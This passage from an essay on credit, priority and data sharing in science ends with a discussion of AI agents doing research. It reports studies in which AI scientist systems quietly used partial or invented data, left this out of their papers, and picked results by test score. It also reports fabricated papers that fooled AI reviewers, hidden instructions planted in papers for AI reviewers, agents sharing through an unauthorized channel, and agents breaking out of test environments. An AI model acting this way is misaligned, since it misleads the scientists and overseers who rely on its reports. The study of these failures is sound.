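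He uses the case of Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University. In 2011 Bem published nine experiments, with more than a thousand participants, that seemed to show people sensing the future. In one, people did better in a memory test on the words they practised only after the test. The paper met the field's standards at the time, and a leading journal accepted it. Stuart Ritchie and two colleagues organized a replication in three laboratories and found no such effect. The journal that had published Bem's paper rejected theirs because it did not accept direct replications, and a second journal rejected it for the same reason.

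Referees check a paper's methods but do not repeat its experiments, so scientists can gain priority for a result before anyone knows whether others can reproduce it. Romero reports that a large project in psychology replicated only about 39 per cent of the published findings it tested. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to replicate 53 landmark studies in cancer research and succeeded with 11 per cent. The cancer papers that failed to replicate had received about as many citations as those that replicated, so the scientists who published them had not lost much credit.

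In a later book, Kitcher suggested that scientists have good reason to check famous results, because refuting one would establish their reputation. Romero replies that this incentive is weak in practice. A successful replication isn't a new finding, and a failed one is hard to publish because, under the usual statistical methods, failing to find an effect seldom proves that the effect is absent. He cites counts in which direct replications make up less than 1 per cent of published findings in the social sciences. In psychology, replications were usually done by the original team, which can repeat its own mistakes.

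These figures do not isolate the effect of the priority rule. Romero blames its combination with journals' policies and statistical practice, and a community could change those while keeping the rule. Journals could, for example, give researchers credit for being the first to carefully replicate an important result. But somebody would have to decide which results deserve this treatment, and researchers who did a tenth replication would still get little credit.

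The objection is also weaker in fields where results can be checked reliably. Romero accepts that Strevens's assumption was reasonable for the discoveries in physics and mathematics that Merton had in mind. A mathematician can check a rival's proof without repeating years of work, and a proof assistant can do much of the checking. A biologist who doubts a rival's experiment usually has to repeat it, which requires the cells, the equipment and several months of work.

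### Races and the quality of research

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied priority races using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit three-dimensional protein structures. The archive is useful for this because it also contains work that lost a race and never became a paper. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports on more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017. The team that came second was almost 20 per cent less likely to publish in a top-ten journal and received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years.

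This penalty is real but much smaller than the one a pure priority rule would impose. If the winning paper gets 100 citations and the loser gets 79, the winner has about 56 per cent of the total. Coming second also made a team only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all. Credit in structural biology therefore lies somewhere between rewarding only the first success and rewarding every success. However, scientists tend to exaggerate the danger of losing, and they decide how fast to work based on what they fear.

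Hill and Stein also studied whether racing lowers the quality of research. Bad research is usually hard to distinguish from research on a hard problem, but the Protein Data Bank has standard measures of how well a structure fits the experimental data. Proteins expected to yield more important results attracted more competitors, and researchers finished those structures faster and at lower quality, so the most valuable problems may get the most hurried work.

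Important proteins might instead have worse structures because they are harder to solve. Hill and Stein tested this explanation by comparing university laboratories with structural genomics groups, which try to solve as many different proteins as possible. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that these groups never publish most of their structures as papers, so they have less to gain from coming first. The link between a protein's importance and poor quality was weaker in their work. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been about as strong for them as for university laboratories. The comparison isn't perfect, because the groups also differ in funding and equipment, but it makes racing a likely part of the cause.

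Careless work can spread even if no scientist decides to cut corners, as Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed with a model in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). In the model, laboratories differ in how much effort they put into each study. Less effort produces more papers but also more false positives. Laboratories with many papers are more likely to produce students who start their own laboratories, and these students keep their teachers' methods. Over the generations, effort falls and false findings multiply, though everyone may sincerely believe that these are the field's normal methods. Adding replication to the model, with a penalty for results that failed to replicate, slowed the decline but did not stop it.

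Smaldino and McElreath's model rewarded the number of publications and gave no extra reward for being first. Leo Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan built a similar model that included the priority rule, described in ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021). Their simulated scientists chose how much data to collect before publishing, and the methods of successful scientists spread. When the first to publish took most of the reward, the population moved towards smaller samples and less reliable results.

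The harm was smaller when the second team also received a worthwhile reward. eLife and the PLoS journals already offer one by letting researchers publish findings identical to ones that have just appeared elsewhere, according to Springer Nature Communities' *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* In the model, the harm was also smaller when each study took more resources to start, because scientists who had already spent those resources had more reason to collect enough data before publishing. Quick research that takes few resources could therefore make hasty work more common, which may be a problem for AI agents that can start a new project with almost none.

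Neither model proves that real science has followed this path. Both assume that successful methods spread largely unchanged, but real students sometimes reject their teachers' habits, and funders sometimes change the rules. The models also show that the outcome depends on what the community rewards. A community that withheld credit until others had reproduced a result would give careful laboratories a better chance, but it would have to wait longer for discoveries and pay for the checking.

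### Credit for the wrong people

In Strevens's account, the community gives credit to whoever made a discovery first. Rubin and Schneider point out that a community rarely makes such a decision. Individual scientists hear about a discovery from someone they know and credit either that person or the person they were told about. A scientist gains prestige when enough others credit them for the discovery.

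In 1935, for example, Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but few physicists noticed. John Bell found the same flaw independently in the 1960s and got the credit. By then, a working theory of the kind the proof was supposed to rule out had made the question more interesting.

Rubin and Schneider built a model to see who would benefit from this process. Two scientists in a network of a hundred make the same discovery at the same time. The others learn of it one by one, and each credits the discoverer whose news reaches them first. A discoverer wins the prestige if at least two-thirds of the community credit her. New scientists prefer to form links with colleagues who already have many, so older members tend to be better connected.

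They then added a social group that had few members at first and more later. When a member of the established group and a member of the newer group made the same discovery, the established scientist won about 42.3 per cent of the time, lost about 16.7 per cent, and tied otherwise. Nobody in the model was prejudiced or less able. The newer group's disadvantage soon disappeared when it grew to half the community, but could last indefinitely if it stayed at 10 per cent and people strongly preferred links with their own group.

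This unfairness can also affect the division of labour. In Rubin and Schneider's model, a community works on two research programmes, and the best division is 70 scientists on one and 30 on the other. Newcomers choose a programme based on both the chance of a discovery and the chance that people like them would get credit for it. The community starts at the best division but soon drifts away from it.

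The drift has little effect on the chance of a discovery in this model. With the success probabilities Rubin and Schneider chose, the best division of the hundred scientists gives a 92.2 per cent chance of at least one discovery. Moving twenty of them in either direction reduces this to 91.7 per cent, and putting all hundred on the better programme reduces it to 90.9 per cent. The unequal credit does more harm to the scientists who miss out than to the community's chance of a discovery. Rubin and Schneider also did not compare other reward schemes, so another rule might treat newcomers just as badly.

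Better records of who published first would only partly help. In evolutionary biology, people credit Ernst Mayr with distinguishing the immediate causes of a trait from the evolutionary reasons for it. Kevin Laland and colleagues noted in 2011 that another biologist had made the distinction in the 1930s, decades before Mayr's paper. They still called it "Mayr's distinction" because that was the name their readers knew.

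## Why scientists disclose their results

Kitcher's and Strevens's models of competition assume that scientists announce their discoveries. But a discovery is often a step towards a more important one. A chemist who publishes a new way to make a compound helps everyone who works with that compound, including a rival trying to turn it into a drug before she does. She might therefore do better to wait, even though the community gains if she publishes at once.

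Robert Hooke tried to claim credit for a discovery while keeping it secret. In 1676 he printed fourteen letters in alphabetical order, and two years later he revealed that they could be rearranged into a Latin statement of his law that a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it. The anagram helped him prove that he had the law in 1676. Credit for being first therefore encourages disclosure only if the community refuses to give it for a discovery whose content is kept secret.

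### How priority pays for disclosure

*Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) gives the best-known economic explanation of disclosure, which is that scientists give up control of their findings in exchange for credit for being first.

Any number of people can use a finding without using it up. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, illustrates this with Thomas Jefferson's remark that a man who lights his candle from another's does not darken it. A finding therefore does the most good when it is free, but then nobody can make a living by selling findings. Even a scientist who wanted to sell one would have to describe it to the buyer, who could then use it without paying.

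*On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) describes three remedies. A government can run its own laboratories and give the findings away. It can grant patents and copyrights, which let the owners charge for use. Or it can pay other people to do research on condition that they claim no exclusive rights to the results, which is roughly how university science works.

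Funders cannot see how hard a scientist is thinking. A chemist with no results after three years may have been lazy or unlucky, and she has reason to claim bad luck in either case. So funders have to reward results, which other scientists can judge only once they are public. Rewarding runners-up is risky, because someone who was far behind could copy the winner's paper and claim to have reached the same result independently. Scientists therefore come to own the credit for a discovery by giving up exclusive use of it, which makes this credit an unusual kind of property.

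Scientists who were paid only for making a discovery first would bear all the risk of failure. Universities reduce that risk by paying a salary, usually for teaching, and also reward discoveries with promotions, grants and prizes.

A community might distrust runners-up because they could have copied the winner, but that doesn't justify denying all credit to a runner-up who can prove that she worked independently. She can prove it with a dated deposit in a public archive. Structural biologists who lose a race for a protein structure still get more than half as many citations as the winners.

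On this account, university and industrial researchers treat their findings differently because their institutions have different goals. A chemist who moves from a university to a drug company may run the same experiments but stop publishing the results, since the company profits by keeping rivals from using them. Barba Navaretti and colleagues also compare monks in medieval Europe, whom the Church supported while they copied and checked texts, with Indian logicians, who generally had to find landed patrons and pupils and shared less of what they knew. The comparison is a weak test because these societies differed in many other ways.

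The theory also has a gap, which Barba Navaretti and colleagues acknowledge. Scientists are reluctant to disclose partial results, because a rival might use them to reach the more important result first. The priority rule gives scientists a reason to publish the last step of a project, but philosophers disagree about whether it also gives them a reason to publish the earlier steps.

### Strevens's social contract

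Strevens (2017, *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*) thinks the priority rule gives scientists a strong reason not to share. He defends Merton's norm of communism much as Hobbes defended government, by arguing that self-interested people would agree to it because they would be worse off without it.

In Strevens's model, each research programme has some chance of eventually making a discovery if nobody else makes it first, and programmes improve their chances by exchanging information. Strevens proves that the exchange does not change the odds of coming first when both programmes would succeed, so it does not help a rival overtake the leading team. This holds whether the information makes success more likely, brings every programme's success forward by the same amount of time, or speeds up every programme by the same factor.

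An invented example shows why the teams would still need a contract. The stronger of two teams has a 50 per cent chance of eventually making the discovery, and the weaker has an independent 30 per cent chance. If both would succeed, the stronger team comes first 60 per cent of the time. Learning what the other team knows raises the stronger team's chance to 60 per cent and the weaker team's to 45 per cent.

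| Who shares | Stronger team gets the credit | Weaker team gets the credit | Nobody makes the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.0% | 21.0% | 35.0% |
| Only the stronger team | 41.0% | 31.5% | 27.5% |
| Only the weaker team | 52.8% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| Both | 49.2% | 28.8% | 22.0% |

Each team does better by hiding what it knows, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both share than if they both hide it. They would therefore agree to share, though each would then be tempted to break the agreement. Strevens sees the norm of communism as this agreement, and scientists who condemn secrecy as helping to enforce it.

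A team that is far ahead might not sign an agreement to share. Suppose that the stronger team has a 90 per cent chance of success and the weaker 10 per cent, and that sharing would raise these to 95 and 60 per cent. When both teams are able to succeed, the stronger team's odds of finishing first are the same as before, but both are now able to succeed much more often. The stronger team's chance of getting the credit therefore falls from about 86 to 72 per cent. It might still sign if it expected to be the weaker team on other problems, but a leading laboratory usually has a good idea of how it compares with its rivals.

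The teams could write a contract that required each to share a different amount of information. Strevens replies that such a contract would be too hard to run, because somebody would have to measure how much each team had shared. He thinks that in practice scientists have to choose between sharing everything and sharing nothing. This explains why the contract would be simple, but not why a dominant laboratory would accept it.

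### Heesen's race in stages

Heesen (2017) argues in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* that scientists who care only about credit will often share without any contract. His model divides a project into stages. A scientist who publishes a stage gets credit for it immediately, but everyone else can then start on the next one. If she hides it, she has a head start on the next stage but may lose the credit for the one she has finished.

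A simplified race between two equally fast teams illustrates the choice. The project has two stages, worth c₁ and c₂ in credit. Finishing times are memoryless, which means that a team that has worked on a stage for a long time is no more likely to finish it soon than a team that has just started it. The rival publishes each stage as soon as it finishes it. Our team has just finished stage one.

If the team shares, it gets c₁ for certain. Both teams then start stage two with an equal chance of finishing first, so the team expects

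c₁ + c₂/2

If it hides the result, it works on stage two while the rival is still on stage one. Half the time our team finishes first and collects c₁ + c₂. The other half of the time the rival finishes stage one first, publishes it and takes c₁, which leaves our team with an even chance of c₂. Altogether it expects

c₁/2 + 3c₂/4

A team does better by sharing its stage-one result only if the credit for that stage, c₁, is more than half the credit for stage two, c₂. If both stages are worth 1, the team expects 1.5 by sharing and 1.25 by hiding, so it shares. If stage one is worth only 0.2 and stage two is still worth 1, it expects 0.7 by sharing and 0.85 by hiding, so it hides the result.

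A faster team has more reason to hide its results than a slower one. In a companion report, *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017), Heesen gives an example in which two stages earn equal credit and each team can do the second 50 per cent faster than the first. The faster team gains by hiding only if it is more than twice as fast as its rival.

Heesen also finds that every team shares, however fast it is, if credit relative to difficulty is never higher for a later stage than for an earlier one. Siddhartha Banerjee and colleagues had already shown that sharing is an equilibrium under this condition, meaning that no scientist can gain by being the only one to change her behaviour. Heesen proves that there is no equilibrium in which everybody hides their results, for any number of scientists and stages, if scientists cannot see one another's unpublished work. He also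 argues that scientists who are not perfectly rational would probably reach the sharing equilibrium by adjusting their behaviour over time.

The philosophers Strevens and Heesen disagree partly because they describe different kinds of race. In Strevens's model, there is one prize that may go unclaimed, so both teams can gain by cooperating. In Heesen's model, somebody always finishes the project and the total credit is fixed, so one team's gain is another's loss. Which model fits a real field depends largely on how much credit partial results earn there.

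The credit scientists get for partial results varies a great deal. In 1953, most of the credit for the structure of DNA went to James Watson and Francis Crick, who built the correct model, and much less to Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray measurements they had used. Scientists in such a race have good reason to guard their measurements. By contrast, after Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million, reducing that number was an achievement in itself. Mathematicians posted improvements online and brought it down to 4,680 within a few months.

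Scientists also act on their beliefs about a race, and these may be wrong. Kellogg Insight reports that structural biologists put their chance of being beaten to a result at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent. The effect on sharing is unclear. A scientist who overestimates the risk that a rival will finish stage one has more reason to publish it quickly, but if she overestimates how fast the rival would be on stage two, she has more reason to keep the first stage to herself.

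### Data, code and failed attempts

Both models assume that a scientist shares either all of a result or none of it, and they omit the work of preparing it for other people. A published paper may leave out raw measurements, code and failed attempts. David notes that researchers competing for reputation tend to withhold raw data and write too little documentation for public databases.

Suppose a chemist tests forty catalysts and finds one that works. She earns credit for that one and almost nothing for the thirty-nine failures, although a list of them could save a rival months of work. In the two-team race, this is like setting c₁ to zero, so her expected credit is c₂/2 if she shares the failures and 3c₂/4 if she hides them. Heesen's argument therefore gives her no reason to publish the failures, even in a field that rewards successful partial results well.

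In 2014 Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits measured how often researchers left such results unpublished. They traced social-science experiments that had all used the same American survey programme, so they knew about the experiments that never became papers. Researchers had not written up about 65 per cent of the experiments that found no effect, compared with about 4 per cent of those with strong results. The researchers may not have bothered because journals prefer positive findings, but in most cases no editor had the chance to reject the paper.

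News of a failure can be useful to others. Drug companies have to report trial results to regulators, so rivals can follow each other's projects fairly well. Joshua Krieger found in 2021 that companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival abandoned one that used similar technology. The reporting rules make companies disclose information that they would not have disclosed for credit.

Scientists do not always share data, even after publishing and securing credit. Karen Seashore Louis and colleagues found that 91 per cent of nearly 2,000 geneticists agreed that a scientist should share all relevant data. But in a survey that Eric Campbell and colleagues published in 2002, 47 per cent of geneticists who had asked others for data, materials or information about published work said that someone had refused them at least once in the previous three years.

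Campbell's respondents reported that colleagues had turned down only about 10 per cent of their requests. Researchers who ask strangers for data have done much worse. In 2005 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues requested the data from 141 recent psychology papers so that they could reanalyse it. The papers' authors had all signed an agreement to share with other researchers, but after six months and more than 400 emails, 73 per cent had not done so. In 2022 Mirko Gabelica and colleagues reported on 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said in print that they would share their data. Only 6.8 per cent provided it.

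These figures probably differ partly because of who was asking. A geneticist may want to stay on good terms with a colleague who needs a cell line, but she has little to gain from helping a stranger recheck her analysis, and the stranger might find an embarrassing error. Many of the researchers Gabelica contacted never replied, so nobody knows whether they were hiding something or just ignored an unexpected email.

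Campbell's team asked geneticists who had withheld data why they had done it. The most common reason, given by 80 per cent, was that producing the material or information took too much effort. 64 per cent were protecting a student or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 per cent were protecting their own. Data also gets lost. Timothy Vines and colleagues requested data from 516 biology papers between 2 and 22 years old, and estimated that the odds of a data set still existing fell by 17 per cent a year. Authors had lost track of files or stored them on obsolete disks. So even a scientist with no rivals could leave behind a result that nobody else can use.

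### Copies with a common aim

Suppose the two teams in the invented race are copies of one AI model, and all they want is to finish the project as soon as possible. Each copy takes a year on average to complete a stage. If the first copy to finish stage one shares its result, both work on stage two, and the project takes another six months on average. If it hides the result, the project takes another nine months on average. The copies do not care which of them gets the credit, so they should share the result regardless of the values of c₁ and c₂, and they need neither Strevens's contract nor Heesen's rewards to motivate them.

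The OpenAI agents that shared discoveries through an unauthorized channel behaved much like this. However, common ownership doesn't ensure sharing if the owner rewards each copy for its own results. A copy that gets more computing for publishing a final result, but little for a useful step towards it, has the same incentives as a team racing its rivals. Research City's competition for grants may have this effect. An owner who wants copies to share freely should reward them for the group's progress, or at least give them enough credit for useful steps.

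Copies that want to share everything still have to decide what to record. If a copy tries a method and writes just that it "does not work", another copy may abandon a good method that failed only because of a mistake in the units. A reader could find the mistake in the full log, but the log might run to hundreds of pages. A short summary is easier to use, but the copy that writes it has to guess which details will matter to somebody working on a different problem, and may leave out the one that matters most.

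Copies of one AI model can share their work more easily than human scientists can. Barba Navaretti and colleagues distinguish knowledge that can be written down from skills learned through practice and demonstration. A chemist may need weeks in another laboratory to learn a technique that its published methods describe badly. Copies of one model already have the same trained skills, so they mostly need to pass on what has happened since they started work. They can also write documentation much faster than people, which weakens the most common excuse geneticists gave for withholding material.

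Faster writing makes more work for readers. If a thousand copies of an AI each wrote one page an hour, a copy that read everything the others wrote would have about a thousand pages to read every hour. Somebody has to decide which copies receive a result, or build an archive that they can search. Even with an archive, a copy may not think to search if it doesn't know that anyone has worked on its problem. So even a population whose members want to help each other needs rules about records and who receives them.

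If the copies work for rival companies, the motive for secrecy also returns. Two drug companies might rent the same model and each tell its copies to keep their results secret, even though the copies would have identical training and could understand each other's notes perfectly. A company usually gets most of its reward from the finished product, so partial results earn it little and Heesen's condition for sharing is not met.

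*Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) analyses the conflict between companies that want to protect their findings and employed scientists who want to publish them. A company that forbids publication may find it harder to hire good scientists. AI copies cannot turn down the job, so replacing human scientists with copies would remove one of the pressures on companies to disclose their results.

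Philosophers disagree about whether secret research counts as science. In *To Be Scientific Is To Be Communist*, Bright and Heesen tentatively suggest that the norm of sharing work for public scrutiny makes research scientific. On that view, copies of an AI model could discover something true without doing science if their company kept the work secret. Whether or not the work counts as science, scientists outside the company would be unable to check the discovery or build on it.

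Rival companies might still share findings that do not help anyone win the race. A company that discovers why its agents keep breaking out of their test environment could warn its competitors without giving up much of its lead. But the same finding may also show competitors how to build more capable agents, which would give the company a reason to keep it secret.

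## The view that restricting argument to empirical tests does the work

Two chemists may share all their results, accept the same measurements, and still support different theories because they find different things plausible. Under Strevens's iron rule, they may believe either theory but must argue for it in public only with empirical tests. He thinks this restriction explains most of modern science's success.

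### Eddington's eclipse

Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian figure. In May 1919 British astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun to test the two predictions. Strevens, in *The Essential Subjectivity of Science*, a chapter of *The Knowledge Machine*, describes the two telescopes they used in Brazil. One gave 0.86 seconds, almost exactly the Newtonian figure, and the other gave rather more than Einstein's. Arthur Eddington favoured Einstein and dismissed the first telescope's result, arguing that the Sun's heat had probably distorted its mirror. This was possible, since a shift of a sixtieth of a millimetre on the photographic plates was enough to change which theory the result supported, but nobody could check afterwards whether the mirror had been distorted.

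Strevens concludes from the case that a theory predicts nothing without further assumptions about instruments, conditions and other theories, so a scientist who gets an unwelcome result can always blame one of the assumptions. No rule determines which one to blame, and she has to go by what seems plausible to her. In the nineteenth century, for example, Lord Kelvin calculated from the heat of the Earth's crust that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, too young for Darwin's theory. Physicists trusted the calculation and biologists trusted evolution, and both had good reasons.

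The eclipse may be a weaker example than Strevens suggests. The physicist and historian Daniel Kennefick has argued that Frank Dyson, whose staff at Greenwich analysed the Brazilian plates, had sound technical reasons to distrust the first telescope, because its star images were out of focus. When astronomers remeasured its plates with modern equipment in 1979, they got about 1.55 seconds, much closer to Einstein's figure. Dyson and Eddington still had to make a judgement in 1919, but Eddington's preferences may have influenced it less than Strevens implies.

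### A rule for continuing an argument

In *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, Strevens states the rule in two parts. Scientists should try to settle all arguments by empirical testing. To test one hypothesis against another, they must make an observation with a possible outcome that only one of the two, together with its supporting assumptions, can explain.

He illustrates the rule with two invented professors who disagree about how the Sun's heat crosses empty space. One thinks it travels as rays, like light, and the other that it is a fluid. They agree to test whether a pane of glass slows it down. If it doesn't, the defender of the fluid can say that it runs through glass as water runs through a fishing net. But then many panes should slow it, so they can stack up panes and measure again. The loser of each round can always find an excuse, but each excuse suggests another test, so the professors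 keep collecting data as they argue.

The rule applies only to what scientists say officially, and Strevens calls it "a kind of speech code". A physicist can therefore spend her career on a theory because she finds it beautiful. She can also publish the theory before she has evidence for it, as long as it is meant for testing, as Physics World notes in its review.

Because only data can win an argument, ambitious people put their energy into collecting data. Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally raced each other for years to find the structure of TRH, a hormone that the brain produces in tiny amounts. Schally estimated that he had processed brain tissue from 160,000 pigs to get less than a thousandth of a gram of another such hormone. Other researchers also believed that these hormones existed and that the available techniques could reveal them, but gave up. Strevens thinks Guillemin and Schally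 succeeded because they badly wanted to win. Under the priority rule, credit would go to whoever found the structure first, and the iron rule required them to support their claims with data.

As the data accumulate, fewer theories can explain all of them, and people who started with different ideas of what was plausible come to agree. Strevens points out in *Baconian Convergence* that they can come to agree without anyone correcting the bad data. After 1919 so many measurements fitted Einstein's theory that it no longer mattered whether Eddington had been right about the mirror. This convergence works only if later measurements don't share the fault of the earlier ones.

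Strevens also explains that the work has to be so tedious because rival theories can give very different pictures of the universe and still differ only slightly in their predictions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for a shift of about a hundred-thousandth of an inch between two beams of light. They set up their apparatus in a basement, on a sandstone block floating in mercury, because a passing horse could ruin the measurement. He thinks few people would do this kind of work if they could win the argument more easily.

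### Leaving out good reasons

The iron rule requires scientists to ignore considerations that a reasonable person would weigh. Aristotle gave observation priority over philosophy when the two conflicted, but he would not have agreed to ignore philosophy altogether. Strevens argues in *Science's Strategic Irrationality* that Aristotle would have thought the rule threw away a source of information and offered nothing in return. Strevens thinks science took so long to appear because people could not see how well the rule worked without trying it, and they had no good reason to try.

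Few physicists today mind that their journals exclude theology, but many believe a beautiful theory is more likely to be true. On the podcast Night Science, Strevens said that barring beauty from official argument therefore deprives them of valuable information, and called this "strictly speaking, irrational".

That may be too strong. Courts often keep hearsay from juries, even though some of it is true, because jurors might give it too much weight. A scientific community has a similar reason to exclude elegance, since its members disagree about what is elegant and could argue about it for years without measuring anything. The rule can make sense for a group that has no agreed way to judge how much elegance counts for, even though it would make little sense for a lone thinker who could judge this exactly.

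### Objections to the iron rule

Some reviewers found the evidence thin. Book Marks' collection of review excerpts for *The Knowledge Machine* quotes a critic who enjoyed the book but "wanted more proof" and complained that it makes most working scientists look like uncreative drones. The critic acknowledged that the book is a work of philosophy and an ambitious thought experiment. More historical evidence might not settle the matter, because modern science took off only once, in seventeenth-century Europe, together with printing, better lenses and new mathematics. Strevens replies that some of these were not essential, since chemistry, for example, developed without advanced mathematics. His reply rules out some rival explanations but does not show that the iron rule is the right one.

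*Strevens on scientific explanation*, an essay on the website LessWrong, objects that competition between scientists would work almost as well without the rule. Strevens can reply that Greek philosophers also competed, but they could win by clever reasoning and so had little need for precise measurement. The objection is stronger where outsiders can see whether something works. A company that sells batteries has to test them whatever the journals allow, because customers will notice if they fail. Cosmologists have no customers who would notice if a theory failed, so the rule probably matters more to them.

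Other reviewers dislike the idea of a rule that nobody may question. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Machine Stops* compares science to the machine in E. M. Forster's story, which people depend on without understanding or criticizing. SelfAwarePatterns' *The iron rule of science?* (2020) also expresses unease about a central dogma. It reports that Strevens is not sure relaxing the rule would be disastrous but considers it too dangerous to try.

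Physicists have already argued about relaxing the restriction to empirical tests for string theory, because existing instruments can't test most of its distinctive predictions. In 2013 the philosopher Richard Dawid argued that physicists could reasonably gain confidence in the theory without tests, partly because long searches had found no good alternative. George Ellis and Joseph Silk replied in *Nature* a year later that this would damage science. Physicists may neglect a true theory if they keep the restriction, but without it they may spend decades on a false theory that no experiment can rule out.

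### Tedious work without ambition

An AI agent doesn't need Schally's ambition to repeat a measurement a hundred thousand times. It will do so if someone tells it to and pays for the computing. A population of AI researchers might therefore seem not to need the part of the iron rule that drives people to collect data.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, give some reason for doubt. They studied two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that design experiments, run them and write papers. The task was to find a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes. In one experiment, they secretly mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100 per cent in three of its twenty runs, without having looked up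 the test answers. In these and two other runs, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory did similar things in two runs, and its logs recorded faster training or prototyping as a reason. Agents may skip tedious work, even though they don't get bored, if the system that directs them favours quick results that look good.

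Physical tests also remain slow and expensive, even if agents are willing to run them. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to fall almost to zero while laboratory work stays costly. Computers can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but chemists still have to make a crystal to confirm that it exists. Simulations can help weed out bad ideas, but they are often crude, and agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulation but fail in reality. Somebody therefore has to choose which crystals to make before there are any test results. The iron rule doesn't cover that choice, so elegance and hunches may matter more than before.

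Agents built on different models, or with different instructions, may also disagree about what is plausible. Each can write a persuasive defence of almost any theory in seconds, so a debate in prose could go on indefinitely. They would need an agreed test and a record of the result that either side can check, as Strevens's two professors had. But if copies of one model all find the same theory plausible, perhaps none of them will ask for the test that would refute it.

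### Whether agents revise their claims

A record of tests helps only if agents revise their conclusions when a result contradicts them. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied this in more than 25,000 runs with three language models. Some tasks mainly required the agent to follow a procedure, such as simulating a molecule, while others required it to form and test hypotheses. In one task of the second kind, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes, with a limited amount of sample.

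Ríos-García and colleagues then sampled the traces, which are the agents' step-by-step records, and labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a change of belief and so on.

| What the agent did | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief because a result refuted it | 26% |
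| Used several independent lines of evidence on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures count traces rather than results, so an agent that overlooked one result in a long run could fall into the 68 per cent. The 26 per cent is a share of all the labelled traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent. There was no human comparison group, and Mitroff's lunar scientists, too, hardly moved from their theories in three years. One of the three tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the labelling, although in a sample of 25 traces its labels matched those of human experts slightly more often than the experts' labels matched each other. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

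Better software around the model might not help much. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two common designs for this software. The choice of design accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the variation in success that their statistical analysis explained, while the AI model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent. They also gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. This helped with procedural tasks, but in the ion task and others like it, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. They conclude that developers will have to train models to reason differently.

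But neither design required an agent to write down what it believed. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes an agent give each hypothesis a probability and revise it after seeing the evidence. A comparison agent without the protocol ran tests but never explicitly updated a belief. With the protocol, the agent moved some hypotheses from likely to unlikely, or the reverse, in response to evidence. Its early favourites seem to have survived, either because they were good or because the agent didn't test them hard enough. *EvoSCM* (2026) has agents keep several competing causal models and check them all against the accumulated evidence, which should make it harder to cling to a favourite.

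An agent can also notice that its evidence is missing and still give the same answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents analysed altered biological data. Harmless changes, such as renaming the genes, affected the answers no more than rerunning the same task did. When the evidence for the expected answer was gone, agents using Anthropic's Claude models noticed the loss but still received 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit. Answers often stayed the same even when the evidence was reversed. The samples were small, with 18 tasks in one set and 4 in the other, each run three times.

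The agents might have known the expected answers from published papers. A human biologist might also trust an established finding over one strange data set, and the iron rule lets her believe what she likes in private. But if she publishes an analysis of that data set, she has to argue from the data.

Contrary results can also go unreported, so that no one has to respond to them. Machine-learning researchers normally set aside some test data and use it once, at the end, to check their chosen method. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments from a project and asked it to choose the best. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose this candidate in 49 per cent of trials, up from none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory the figure rose from 1 to 10 per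 cent. Choosing by test score hides unfavourable results, as when a psychologist runs five studies and publishes only the one that worked.

### Reviewers and presentation

A reviewer who sees only the finished paper has little chance of catching this. Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor to judge whether projects contained a particular flaw, which half of them did. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time when it saw only the paper, about the same as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74 per cent of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects.

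Authors can also influence AI reviewers directly. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which changes to a paper's abstract or text manipulated an AI reviewer or the system that assigns reviewers. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews.

Journals can strip out hidden text, but protecting an AI reviewer from exaggeration is harder. Later in 2025 Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had an AI system write papers about experiments that nobody had run. Its tactics included claiming large improvements, choosing weak methods for comparison and adding impressive statistics. With the most successful tactics, AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of the papers. Some reviewers noted signs of possible fabrication and still gave scores high enough for acceptance, much as the Claude agents noticed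 that their evidence was missing and kept their answers. Human referees can be swayed too, as the experiment with Vernon Smith's name showed, but they cannot review thousands of papers a day.

### Proof checkers in mathematics

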